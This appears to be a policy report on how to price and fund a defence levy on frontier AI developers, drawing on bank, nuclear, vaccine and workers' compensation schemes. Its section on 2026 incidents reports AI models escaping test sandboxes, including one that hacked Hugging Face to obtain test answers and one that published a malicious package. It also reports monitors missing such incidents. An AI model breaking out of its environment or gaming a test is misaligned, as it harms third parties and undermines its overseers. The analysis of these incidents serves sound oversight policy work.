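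The Single Resolution Fund helps pay for dealing with failing banks in the EU's banking union. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/63* (2015) sets out how to divide contributions among banks. Each bank's share depends on its exposure, which is what it owes excluding its own capital and insured deposits, and on a risk multiplier that runs from 0.8 to 1.5.

To set the multiplier, the authority ranks banks on each of several indicators and sorts them into groups of equal size. It combines the results using fixed weights: 50% for risk exposure, 20% for funding, 10% for the bank's importance to the economy and 20% for other risks, such as complexity. It then rescales the combined scores so that the safest bank gets a multiplier of 0.8 and the riskiest gets 1.5.

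That last step would work badly for frontier AI because there are so few developers. If only two were liable, one would always get 0.8 and the other 1.5, however similar they were. Two equally large developers would split a $100 million bill 35 to 65 because of a trivial difference in their scores. The regulator should instead score each developer against a fixed standard.

Two of the EU's other rules for bank levies would also work well for AI developers. Most small banks pay a lump sum of €1,000 to €50,000 and skip the calculation. A bank that misses the deadline for submitting its data can be given the highest multiplier, so banks don't benefit from withholding unfavourable data.

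The EU has also found that a detailed rating is hard to maintain. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/63* (2026) removes one of the original indicators, which measured how far a bank exceeded its required cushion against losses. After changes in the law, banks could no longer all report the figure in the same way. The indicator affected contributions by only about 1% to 3% on average, so the Commission decided that fixing it wasn't worth the extra paperwork.

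In both systems, size can easily outweigh risk. The riskiest European bank pays less than twice as much as the safest bank of the same size, while the riskiest American bank pays 6.4 times as much before the funding adjustments. Suppose Alder and Birch, with revenues of $45 billion and $5 billion, split the earlier $100 million defence bill using revenue as the exposure, and Birch's models cause $80 million of the burden.

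| Multipliers | Birch pays | Alder pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $90 million |
| European range, 0.8 for Alder and 1.5 for Birch | $17 million | $83 million |
| American range, 5 for Alder and 32 for Birch | $42 million | $58 million |
| What would match the burden, 1 for Alder and 36 for Birch | $80 million | $20 million |

No legislature is likely to let a rater charge one firm 36 times the rate of another. A better solution is to choose an exposure that already varies with the burden, so the multiplier has less to correct.

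### How banks responded to risk pricing

The best evidence that risk-rated premiums make firms safer comes from a change in American deposit insurance. Shoukry (2020), in *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard*, used the fact that new premiums reached banks at different times, which meant that similar banks temporarily faced different rewards for being safe. Banks with more to gain from becoming or staying safer were more likely to do so. But the differences in premiums also led to regulatory arbitrage, in which banks rearranged their activities to get better treatment under the rules.

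Europe's experience was less encouraging. After the 2008 financial crisis, many countries introduced levies on bank borrowing, which is only one source of risk. Devereux, Johannesen and Vella estimated in *Can Taxes Tame the Banks?* that the levies raised banks' ratio of equity to assets by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, which made them better able to absorb losses. But the banks also bought riskier assets. The published version adds that any fall in total risk was concentrated among banks that posed little or no threat to financial stability.

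An AI developer could respond in the same way. If the rater scored filters but not the security of model weights, a developer might improve its filters and spend less on guarding its weights. The rating has to cover all the main routes to harm, or it may only shift risk from one route to another.

### Levies without a fine risk rating

The United States taxes vaccines to fund compensation for people they injure, and until 1997 the tax varied with a vaccine's risk. A dose of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough was taxed at $4.56, while a dose of the vaccine against only diphtheria and tetanus was taxed at 6 cents. Congress then replaced these rates with 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents. The tax on the three-disease vaccine fell to $2.25, and the tax on the two-disease vaccine rose to $1.50, 25 times the old rate.

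The flat charge was simpler, and it let Congress add newer vaccines in the same law without first estimating how often each one caused injuries. This works well enough for compensation, since the fund only needs enough money to pay claims. But makers of the safest vaccines now pay far more than their share, and a safer version of an existing vaccine gets no discount. AI developers release new models much more often than drug companies release new vaccines, so the regulator would have even less time to build a record for each model.

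Nuclear power never had detailed risk rating for its largest layer of cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of cover under the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear accident law. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both.

The industry's layer consists of retrospective premiums, which operators pay only after an accident that exhausts the first layer. The maximum premium is the same for every large reactor, whatever its safety record. Divided among about 95 reactors, the layer's $13 billion comes to roughly $137 million each. With equal shares, nobody has to rate each reactor's risk, and accidents are so rare that the record probably gives little basis for charging one reactor more than another. Equal shares are easier to defend for reactors than for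 AI developers, because reactors are much more alike.

The government also used to charge nuclear operators a fee for its own promise to cover losses. It set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount, so an operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running the plant more carefully (Trout 2024, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*).

### Trout's survey of experts

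Trout wants the government to insure AI developers against disasters too large for private insurers, and to charge the developers according to risk. The scheme would be compulsory for anyone training a model above a threshold of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Developers would pay a fee for each training run.

In outline, the fee is the chance of each disaster multiplied by its cost. If a run had a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the fee would be $100 million. A government agency would estimate the cost of each disaster. The probabilities would come from a regular, perhaps yearly, survey of experts, and developers would have to take part.

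To encourage honest answers, Trout uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The main part of the score is

ln(share who gave the answer ÷ share that experts predicted would give it)

Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of a disaster is above 1%. The experts predict on average that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Anyone who said yes scores ln(40 ÷ 25) = 0.47, and anyone who said no scores ln(60 ÷ 75) = −0.22. Higher scores earn more money. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes will usually expect "yes" to be more common than the others predict, and so expect a higher score for giving that answer.

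The method works only if each expert expects most of the others to be honest, and developers have a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests using mostly independent experts, raising the rewards, or ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee. The last option would let each developer raise its rivals' fees. Trout sees that as a safeguard against developers agreeing to give low estimates, but it could also lead them to exaggerate the risk. Large fines for collusion wouldn't stop a firm from exaggerating on its own.

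The method also can't correct a mistake that most experts share, because it scores their answers against each other rather than against actual outcomes. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

The fees would also depend on how the survey questions were worded. Trout's sample question is about a model "trained on compute x". If every question took that form, two developers with equal compute would pay the same fee whatever their safeguards, much like the operators of two equally powerful nuclear plants. For the fees to reward good filters or secure weights, the survey would need questions about individual developers.

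Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research. The government would top up projects that several developers supported. Under the formula, four contributions of $1 million each would produce a budget of $16 million, while one contribution of $4 million would get no top-up.

Later work has mostly examined how far private insurers could take on this role. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argued that they could act partly as regulators because they have reason to study risks and encourage safer designs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies an obstacle it calls charity hazard, in which developers may take too little care if they expect the government to rescue them. This arises only when a disaster is large enough to force an emergency response and the industry is important enough for the government to prop up. Frontier AI could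 well meet both conditions. A compulsory fee would help because developers would pay towards any rescue in advance.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes covering AI catastrophes with the same three layers of coverage used for nuclear accidents. It credits the Price-Anderson Act with giving insurers the confidence to enter the market, and notes that the system has earned the government a modest profit. But that profit is weak evidence that the price was right, because claims from an American nuclear accident have never reached the industry's layer, let alone the government's.

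### Friedman's shared liability

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on American guaranty funds, in which surviving insurers cover the customers of a failed one. Suppose there are three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and Birch causes $50 billion of damage but can pay only $10 billion. If Alder is three times as risky as Cedar, Alder owes $30 billion of the remaining $40 billion and Cedar owes $10 billion.

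The aim is to give developers a reason to watch each other. Alder would want Birch to guard its weights properly, and the two might agree on outside audits or share safety tools. To discourage developers from relying on their rivals' money, Friedman mainly proposes that rivals pay only after the responsible firm has run out of its own. But a developer on the verge of a major safety breakthrough might be worth saving, so Friedman also considers other triggers, such as a fixed amount of damages. Rivals' payments could then be loans to the responsible firm.

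The weak point is how to measure riskiness. Friedman suggests a formula based on inputs such as compute, the number of parameters and AI revenue, and compares it to the FDIC's formula. But the FDIC's scorecard includes examiners' judgments and measures of how well a bank could withstand losses. Friedman's three inputs mostly measure size, so a developer could lower its share by shrinking but not by improving its filters.

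Shared liability also raises no money until a court has found someone liable for a catastrophe. It could be used alongside a defence levy, but it couldn't pay for the patching that hospitals have to do this year.

### What insurers would cover

Insurers' prices would be a useful check on a government rating, because an insurer loses money if it rates a developer too favourably. So far they offer little guidance. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for businesses whose AI tools perform worse than expected. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Prices for AI cover are mostly private, and the price of insuring a shop against a faulty chatbot would be of very little help in estimating the chance of an engineered pathogen.

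*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sets out criteria that help explain the gap. The criteria include random losses that the insurer can assess, a limit on the largest possible loss, and a premium acceptable to both sides. Some everyday AI failures may meet these criteria, but a deliberate attack with a new kind of model fails several, since attackers choose when to act and one flaw could affect thousands of hospitals at once.

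### What a rater would need to see

To rate a developer for a defence levy, somebody would need evidence that outsiders mostly don't have.

| Evidence | Who could supply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How often filters fail | Evaluators working inside the developer | The developer controls their access |
| How many customers misuse the model | The developer, checked against reports from victims | Nobody counts cases that go undetected |
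| How well the developer guards its weights | Security auditors | Security can get worse between audits |
| How much a model helps attackers or weapon makers | Government agencies | The developer may not be able to see or challenge secret evidence |

Setting premiums may require government evidence on how much models help with weapons or cyberattacks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that no private evaluator can make some of these assessments, although insurers could use them to set prices.

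Evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI since October 2026, so they are well placed to see how safeguards perform in practice. But the developers let them in voluntarily. If a bad finding could add $50 million to a levy, a developer would have a strong reason to narrow the evaluators' access or redact more of their reports. A levy law that relied on embedded evaluators would have to guarantee their access and let them report their findings in full to the regulator.

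Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, which will make it harder for them to refuse inspection. The audits could supply basic facts for a risk rating, such as whether a developer follows its own security rules. But a developer can pass that check with weak rules, so a clean audit shouldn't automatically lead to a low premium.

The rater's independence matters as much as its access. The FDIC chooses how to rate each bank, and its fund loses money if it is too lenient. An AI evaluator has no such stake, and it may hope for more work from the developer it is rating. The regulator should therefore appoint the raters, pay them from the levy and rotate them between developers, though rotation means that each new team has to learn how a developer's systems work.

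### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

A rater can learn from frequent harms. If it expects 100 cases of fraud through Birch's service and investigators find 400, it can raise Birch's multiplier the following year. The FDIC likewise revised its pricing in 2011 and 2016 after dealing with hundreds of failed banks.

Catastrophes don't provide that kind of feedback. Suppose developers complete 100 training runs without a disaster:

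| True chance of disaster per run | Chance of 100 runs without one | Fee for a $100 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | $100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | $10 million |

A clean record is almost as likely if the risk is 1 in 1,000 as if it is 1 in 10,000, yet the premium is ten times higher at the greater risk. Experts may have good reasons to prefer one figure, but they can't settle the disagreement from the record. A premium of $37.4 million would suggest far more knowledge of the risk than anyone has, and a low premium could persuade a developer's managers that its model was safe.

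A more detailed assessment would also give developers more to dispute. If the regulator scored 40 indicators, each firm could contest the few that raised its premium most, as banks do with interest-only mortgages. A few broad bands would miss some real differences, but fewer disputes would affect a firm's premium unless it was close to the edge of a band.

For a defence levy, the rater should focus its detailed assessment on costs that arise from a model's use, where misuse is common enough to check its judgments against. A multiplier on hours or tokens could reward a developer for vetting its customers, which a plain charge on use doesn't do. For stolen or published weights, a few bands based on checkable facts would be safer than an estimated probability, and an open-weight model would go into the highest band.

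## Adjusting contributions to incident histories

Experience rating raises or lowers a firm's payment according to its past incidents, whereas an advance assessment estimates what might go wrong at a developer. American insurers have long used experience rating for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work.

### How much weight a record deserves

An employer's premium starts from its payroll and a standard rate for its kind of work. The insurer then applies a multiplier based on the employer's past claims, usually over about three years. A bad record may be partly bad luck, so the insurer gives it only some weight. A standard formula for that weight is

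Z = n ÷ (n + K)

multiplier = Z × r + (1 − Z)

- n is the number of years of record.
- r is the firm's incident rate divided by the average rate for all firms, allowing for size.
- K measures how much luck affects the record. It is the random variation in a firm's yearly incidents divided by the variation in firms' true underlying rates.
- Z is the credibility of the record, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (rely on it completely).

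Suppose a developer has a four-year record, K is 16 and its incident rate is three times the average. Z is 4 ÷ (4 + 16) = 0.2, so the multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 = 1.4. If the developer had no incidents in those four years, its multiplier would be 0.8.

K is larger when incidents are rarer. If incidents happen at random and the standard deviation of firms' true rates equals the average rate, K is 1 divided by the average number of incidents per firm per year.

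| Type of incident | Average for one developer | K | Z after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud using the model | 100 a year | 0.01 | 99.8% |
| Serious break-in | One every 16 years | 16 | 20% |
| Disaster | One every 1,000 years | 1,000 | 0.4% |

Z is also the discount a developer receives for a clean record. A developer with a $50 million bill would save about $200,000 after four years without a disaster, which is far too little to pay for better security.

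Having only a handful of developers creates two more problems. First, a developer's own incidents raise the average it is compared with. If two equally large developers are liable, neither can have a rate more than twice the average, even if it causes every incident. Second, the regulator has to estimate K by comparing firms. An insurer can compare thousands of employers, but with five developers K would be mostly guesswork. In the example, lowering K from 16 to 4 would raise the multiplier from 1.4 to 2.

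### Fewer deaths, and fewer claims

The best evidence that charging employers for injuries makes workplaces safer comes from data on deaths, which employers can't easily hide. In *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, Moore and Viscusi (1989) combined a 1982 survey of workers with death rates by state and industry, and used differences in state benefits to estimate that workplace death rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. But this estimate is for the whole system, including premiums that barely respond to a small firm's injury record.

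Ontario provides a more direct test because it introduced experience rating for forestry and construction in 1984. *Efficiency Effects of Premium-Setting Regimes under Workers' Compensation* (Bruce and Atkins, 1993) found that death rates in both industries then fell significantly.

Fewer injury claims can mean fewer accidents or less reporting. *The Impact of Workers' Compensation Experience Rating on Employer Appeals Activity* (Hyatt and Kralj, 1995) found that experience-rated employers in Ontario were more likely to appeal against workers' claims. Harry Arthurs's official review of the province's system, *Funding Fairness* (2012), concluded that some employers had almost certainly been suppressing claims and that the compensation board had done too little to stop them.

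Nobody knows how many claims experience rating suppresses. In *How Many Injured Workers Do Not File Claims for Workers' Compensation Benefits?* (2002), Shannon and Lowe used a survey of 2,500 Canadian workers. Of the 143 whose injuries seemed to qualify for compensation, 57 (40%) had not filed a claim. Some probably thought the injury too minor to bother with, so the figure measures underreporting but not how much of it is due to employers.

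American unemployment insurance uses experience rating to discourage layoffs. An employer's tax rate rises as its former workers claim benefits, but only up to a maximum, after which further layoffs don't raise it. *On Layoffs and Unemployment Insurance* (Topel, 1983) attributed roughly 30% of unemployment from temporary layoffs to this incomplete rating. A cap on an AI developer's multiplier would have the same weakness, since a developer already at the cap would owe nothing more for its next incident.

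Anderson and Meyer's *The Effects of the Unemployment Insurance Payroll Tax on Wages, Employment, Claims and Denials* (2000) examines Washington State's 1985 switch to experience-rated unemployment taxes. Claims fell and denials rose, so here too employers seem to have responded partly by contesting claims. Employers passed most of the industry's average tax on to workers through lower wages, but much less of the difference between their own rate and the average. That is encouraging for an AI levy, because a developer would find it hard to pass on a surcharge that its rivals don't pay.

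Suppression of incident reports is likely to be worse with AI. An injured worker knows about the injury and gets money for reporting it. A company may never notice that an AI model has broken into its systems, and if it does, it may not know whose model was responsible.

### What developers have to report

Developers already have to report some incidents to state governments. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives them 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident". Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, they have 72 hours after deciding that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

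The two laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, and it can be any of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.
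- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under these definitions, a rating rule would have almost no incidents to count. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the first three categories require actual harm, and that Illinois uses the same definition. If no developer reported any incidents, the average rate would be zero and nobody could calculate r.

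The reports also contain little detail, since they need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York's regulator could ask for more, because it can make rules about information after an incident, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's agency has no such broad power, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* explains.

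Both states exempt the reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised totals, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Experience rating could undermine this confidentiality. If four developers split a fixed bill and three of them see their shares fall, they can work out that the fourth has had an incident. Another state that wanted to use the reports for its own levy would also need access to them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

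California's rules may become broader. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and require independent oversight, but these are not yet law. OpenAI has also asked California to toughen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

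### The cybersecurity-test incidents of 2026

A series of incidents in 2026 shows that a simple rating rule could work badly. In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. They had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. A misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet, although they had been told they had no access. In one case, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. In another, a model reached several hundred rows of a company's data. Neither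 of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed anything.

In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Meta and Google had similar incidents:

- Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). This also resulted from a configuration error.
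- Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that the model guessed some passwords and found others online, and stopped after determining that the systems belonged to real companies. Google said there was no damage. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported the incidents first, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

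None of the cases disclosed by early September triggered California's reporting rule, according to Mission Local, and a state official said the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold". A levy based on official reports would therefore not have reflected any of these cases.

A levy based on public disclosures would have done worse. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were equally large and split a $100 million bill, with Z at 0.2. The September count includes the hijacking of a German website in May, which Reuters linked to OpenAI's agents, according to Mission Local.

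| Developer | Incidents public by 31 July | Bill | Incidents public by 30 September | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | $35 million | 4 | $28 million |
| OpenAI | 1 | $25 million | 2 | $24 million |
| Google | 0 | $20 million | 3 | $26 million |
| Meta | 0 | $20 million | 1 | $22 million |

Under the rule, Anthropic would have owed $15 million more than Google on 31 July, although Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Anthropic's disclosure would have raised its own levy from $20 million to $35 million and lowered OpenAI's from $40 million to $25 million.

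The charge would also have given Anthropic a reason to delete its transcripts instead of looking for a fourth incident, much as a levy based on test results discourages testing.

These incidents may not belong on each developer's separate record. The same testing company, Irregular, was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, so several of them may partly reflect one contractor's mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further incident, which Britain's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests. The institute had deliberately given Claude internet access. If the levy counted that incident against Anthropic, developers would have a reason to keep government testers out.

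### Charging for severity

A simple count of incidents gives a guessed password the same weight as a piece of malware. A regulator could instead give each incident points for severity. Suppose Alder has four minor incidents worth one point each, and Birch has one serious incident worth ten. If they are equally large and split $100 million with Z at 0.2, Alder pays $56 million under a simple count but about $46 million under points. This would help developers that disclose many small problems.

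The drawback is that someone has to judge severity, often before the facts are clear. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but its later assessment found that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Outside observers can disagree too. An incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has two entries for what appears to be the same Meta incident. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says the model altered another company's systems and counts this as harm. A regulator that relied on the monitor could have charged Meta twice.

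Severity also depends on luck. The malicious package was online for only about an hour before the software registry's security systems removed it. American workers' compensation limits the effect of luck by giving less weight to the part of a claim above a set amount. An AI levy could do the same, though developers would then pay less than the full cost of the harm from the largest incidents.

### Reporting near misses for free

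A near miss might be a model that reaches the open internet but doesn't enter anyone's systems. If reporting near misses doesn't affect a firm's levy, the regulator should hear about more of them and can warn other developers. In aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting system can generally avoid a penalty. Most American states take a milder approach in workers' compensation, counting only 30% of the cost of claims that involve medical bills but no lost wages when setting employers' premiums.

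Arnold and Llerena suggest letting AI companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. This would work well for learning about new dangers but would make it impossible to rate individual firms.

If developers can report near misses without raising their levy, only serious incidents affect the multiplier. The regulator then can't use its most plentiful data to set the multiplier, so K rises and a developer's record gets less weight. Developers would also try to classify serious incidents as near misses, so the law should make the boundary between them easy to check. A reasonable boundary would be entry into an outsider's system without permission.

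### Penalising concealment

Another approach is to make hiding an incident cost more than reporting it. A developer that cares only about money will report if

F > c × (1 − q) ÷ q

Here c is the extra levy for a reported incident, q is the chance that the regulator would discover the incident if the developer concealed it, and F is the penalty for concealment, on top of the levy. If an incident adds $15 million to the levy and the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering it, the penalty has to exceed $135 million.

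Existing penalties are far lower. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. In the New York State Senate text, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones also have to report. With a 10% chance of discovery and a $1 million penalty, concealment becomes profitable once the extra levy exceeds about $111,000.

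Raising the penalty has drawbacks too. Developers might send the regulator too many trivial reports, and courts may be reluctant to impose a nine-figure fine for a late form. A penalty for concealment also wouldn't apply to a developer that never looked for incidents, because it would have nothing to conceal. The law would have to require developers to keep transcripts and search them, and penalise those that didn't.

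### Independent detection

Better detection reduces the penalty needed. If the chance of discovery were 50% instead of 10%, a penalty just above $15 million would be enough. Detection by outsiders would also stop a developer from improving its record by searching less.

To check for incidents inside a developer, outsiders would need access to a huge amount of confidential material. In Anthropic's wider search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts selected by an automated scan. At five minutes each, people would have needed about 770,000 hours. AI reviewers cost much less but can make mistakes. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the malicious-package incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

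Developers can also limit investigators' access. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, investigated the OpenAI attack, OpenAI restricted them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wider access to investigate its incidents, initially for eight weeks. Experience rating would need the same guaranteed access as a risk rating.

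Fraud cases are easier to use because banks and their customers notice many of them without the developer's help. They are also frequent enough to justify a high Z, the weight given to a developer's own record. The main difficulty is tracing each case to a model, which may require developers to label their models' output or check their logs when a bank asks. If investigators could trace cases reliably, fraud would be the best place to start experience rating.

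### Pooling incidents across firms

For rare incidents, the regulator could pool all developers' records. After a serious incident, it would raise the total levy and divide it among developers using the normal base, without changing any firm's multiplier. Pooling also suits incidents with a common cause, such as a contractor that several developers use.

Suppose four equally large developers share a $15 million increase in the levy after each incident. Reporting an incident then costs the responsible developer $3.75 million, instead of the $15 million it would pay alone. If a concealed incident has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty needed to prevent concealment falls from $135 million to about $34 million.

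But the levy's reward for preventing an incident also falls by three-quarters, and the three careful developers pay most of the increase. Combining the data doesn't solve the problem of rare disasters either. Over four years, four developers produce a combined record of only 16 years. If each has one disaster every 1,000 years on average, the chance that this record includes even one is about 1.6%.

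## Credits for developers' own defensive spending

In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to help water utilities, local governments, small banks and other defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists subsidised access to the company's cybersecurity models, training and technical support. If a state then charged OpenAI a defence levy, the company could reasonably ask for a credit, a reduction in the levy for its own approved spending.

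### Why a legislature might allow credits

A developer can sometimes defend other people more cheaply than a public fund can, because it already has the model and the engineers. Suppose Alder could repair flaws in hospital software for $10 million, while a public fund would pay contractors $25 million for the same work. Without a credit, Alder owes its full levy whether or not it makes the repairs, so it will probably leave them to the fund. A credit for the full $10 million would save the fund a net $15 million.

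A developer may also act faster than a new public agency. OpenAI wants defenders to use the $1 billion within six months, and a new agency could easily take that long to hire staff.

The main objection to these credits is that developers will choose spending that helps themselves. Free access to a model lets a water utility look for flaws, but it also makes the utility a likely customer. The credit also leaves the fund with less money for things that no developer sells. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that many critical services also need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect.

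If the law keeps the fund at a fixed size, other developers have to replace the money lost to the credit, so Birch pays for Alder's choice of project. Developers would also lobby over which spending qualifies. Faivre and Cen list political capture among the limitations of AI taxes in general, and a credit creates another opportunity for it.

### Who gains from each kind of spending

The credit rate should equal the share of the benefit that reaches outsiders. Suppose the last dollar worth spending on a project brings exactly $1 of benefit, 75 cents of it to outsiders. The developer gains only 25 cents, so it will spend that dollar only if a 75% credit covers the other 75 cents. A higher rate would pay for projects that cost more than they are worth.

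This assumes that nothing else in the levy already rewards the developer for helping outsiders. The rates below are rough judgments, since nobody has measured these shares.

| Spending | Who gains | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the developer's own weights | Mostly the developer | None |
| Safeguards on its own model | Mostly possible victims of misuse | None if the levy already falls with misuse, otherwise up to 50% |
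| Repairing other people's software | Mostly outsiders | 75% |
| Free tools and model access for defenders | Defenders, and the developer's sales team | 50% of what they cost to provide |

In the earlier example, the theft of Alder's weights would cost outsiders $100 million. Suppose Alder would also lose $400 million of business. Outsiders then get a fifth of the benefit from better security, which would justify a 20% credit. But a risk-rated levy already charges less for well-guarded weights, and the prospect of losing $400 million gives Alder its own reason to guard them.

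Safeguards are a harder case because outsiders gain so much from them. If Alder pays a levy of $50,000 for each case of misuse, a filter that prevents 200 cases saves victims $10 million and takes $10 million off Alder's levy. With a 50% credit as well, Alder would be willing to spend up to $20 million on the filter, twice what it is worth to the victims. Under a plain revenue base, the filter wouldn't lower the levy, so a credit would make sense. Spending on the filter would still be difficult to check, because the engineers who build filters also work on the rest of the product.

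The highest rate, 75%, should go to repairs of other people's software, but only for open-source projects and for hospitals, utilities and local governments with little money. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, for example, are launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which gives defenders early access to its models. They can afford their own repairs, and all three sell access to Anthropic's model.

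### Spending that would have happened anyway

Additionality is the extent to which spending would not have happened without the credit. Suppose Alder spends $80 million on repairs and claims a 50% credit, but would have spent $60 million anyway. The fund loses $40 million, while defensive spending rises by only $20 million. Alder is $20 million better off, because it saves $40 million on its levy and spends only $20 million more.

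The fund's cost for each dollar of new defence is

credit rate ÷ share of the spending that is new

Here that is 0.5 ÷ 0.25, or $2, so the credit is worthwhile only if Alder's repairs do more than twice as much good per dollar as the fund's own projects.

Paying the credit only on spending above a baseline works much better. If Alder spends $80 million and the baseline is $60 million, it gets 50% of the $20 million difference. The fund loses $10 million instead of $40 million, but Alder has the same incentive to spend more because it still receives 50 cents for each extra dollar.

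Nobody can observe what a developer would have spent without a credit, and the choice of baseline year could matter a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced large defence programmes in 2026, when no levy credit was on offer. OpenAI's nonprofit arm also planned to spend $1 billion that year on AI-related causes, including protection against biological threats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026). A 2025 baseline would treat nearly all of this spending as new. Legislators would also have to decide whether a developer can claim the credit for its foundation's grants.

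A 2026 baseline would put developers that already spend heavily on defense at a disadvantage. OpenAI might have to spend more than $1 billion before it earned any credit, while a rival that had spent nothing would earn credit from its first dollar. Adding a common minimum, such as a fixed share of revenue, would narrow the gap. I'd be wary of replacing the baseline with the common minimum, since that would give developers credit for spending they were already doing.

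A baseline also has to grow with the firm. If a developer's revenue doubles and it keeps spending the same share on defence, half of that spending would count as new under a fixed baseline.

### Relabelled research in China

Firms can also claim credit for ordinary costs by relabelling them. From 2008, China's InnoCom programme cut corporate income tax from 25% to 15% for approved firms whose research spending reached a set share of sales. The threshold was 3% for large firms, 4% for medium firms and 6% for small firms.

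Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Many firms reported research spending just above the threshold that qualified firms of their size for a tax cut. Other administrative costs dropped abruptly at the same threshold. For large firms, the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to report. Firms had most likely moved items such as salaries and travel into the research category, though some may have shifted real resources or kept better accounts.

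Chen and colleagues used a model of how firms choose between real research and relabelling to estimate that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled. At that rate, an $80 million defence claim would include about $19 million of ordinary costs. Security staff would be an obvious place to look for relabelled costs at an AI developer, since the same people might protect the company's own network and scan a utility's software on the same day.

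The firms found it harder to invent expenses outright, because the Chinese tax authority had invoices from their business partners. Levy administrators could therefore accept outside invoices more readily than internal staff costs.

Chen and colleagues also found that a threshold can work better than a simple credit when relabelling is common, because the government can concentrate its audits on fewer firms. That advantage mostly disappears with frontier AI, because a regulator with half a dozen developers can audit all of them every year. It therefore has little reason to create a threshold for them to cluster around.

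### Britain's apprenticeship levy

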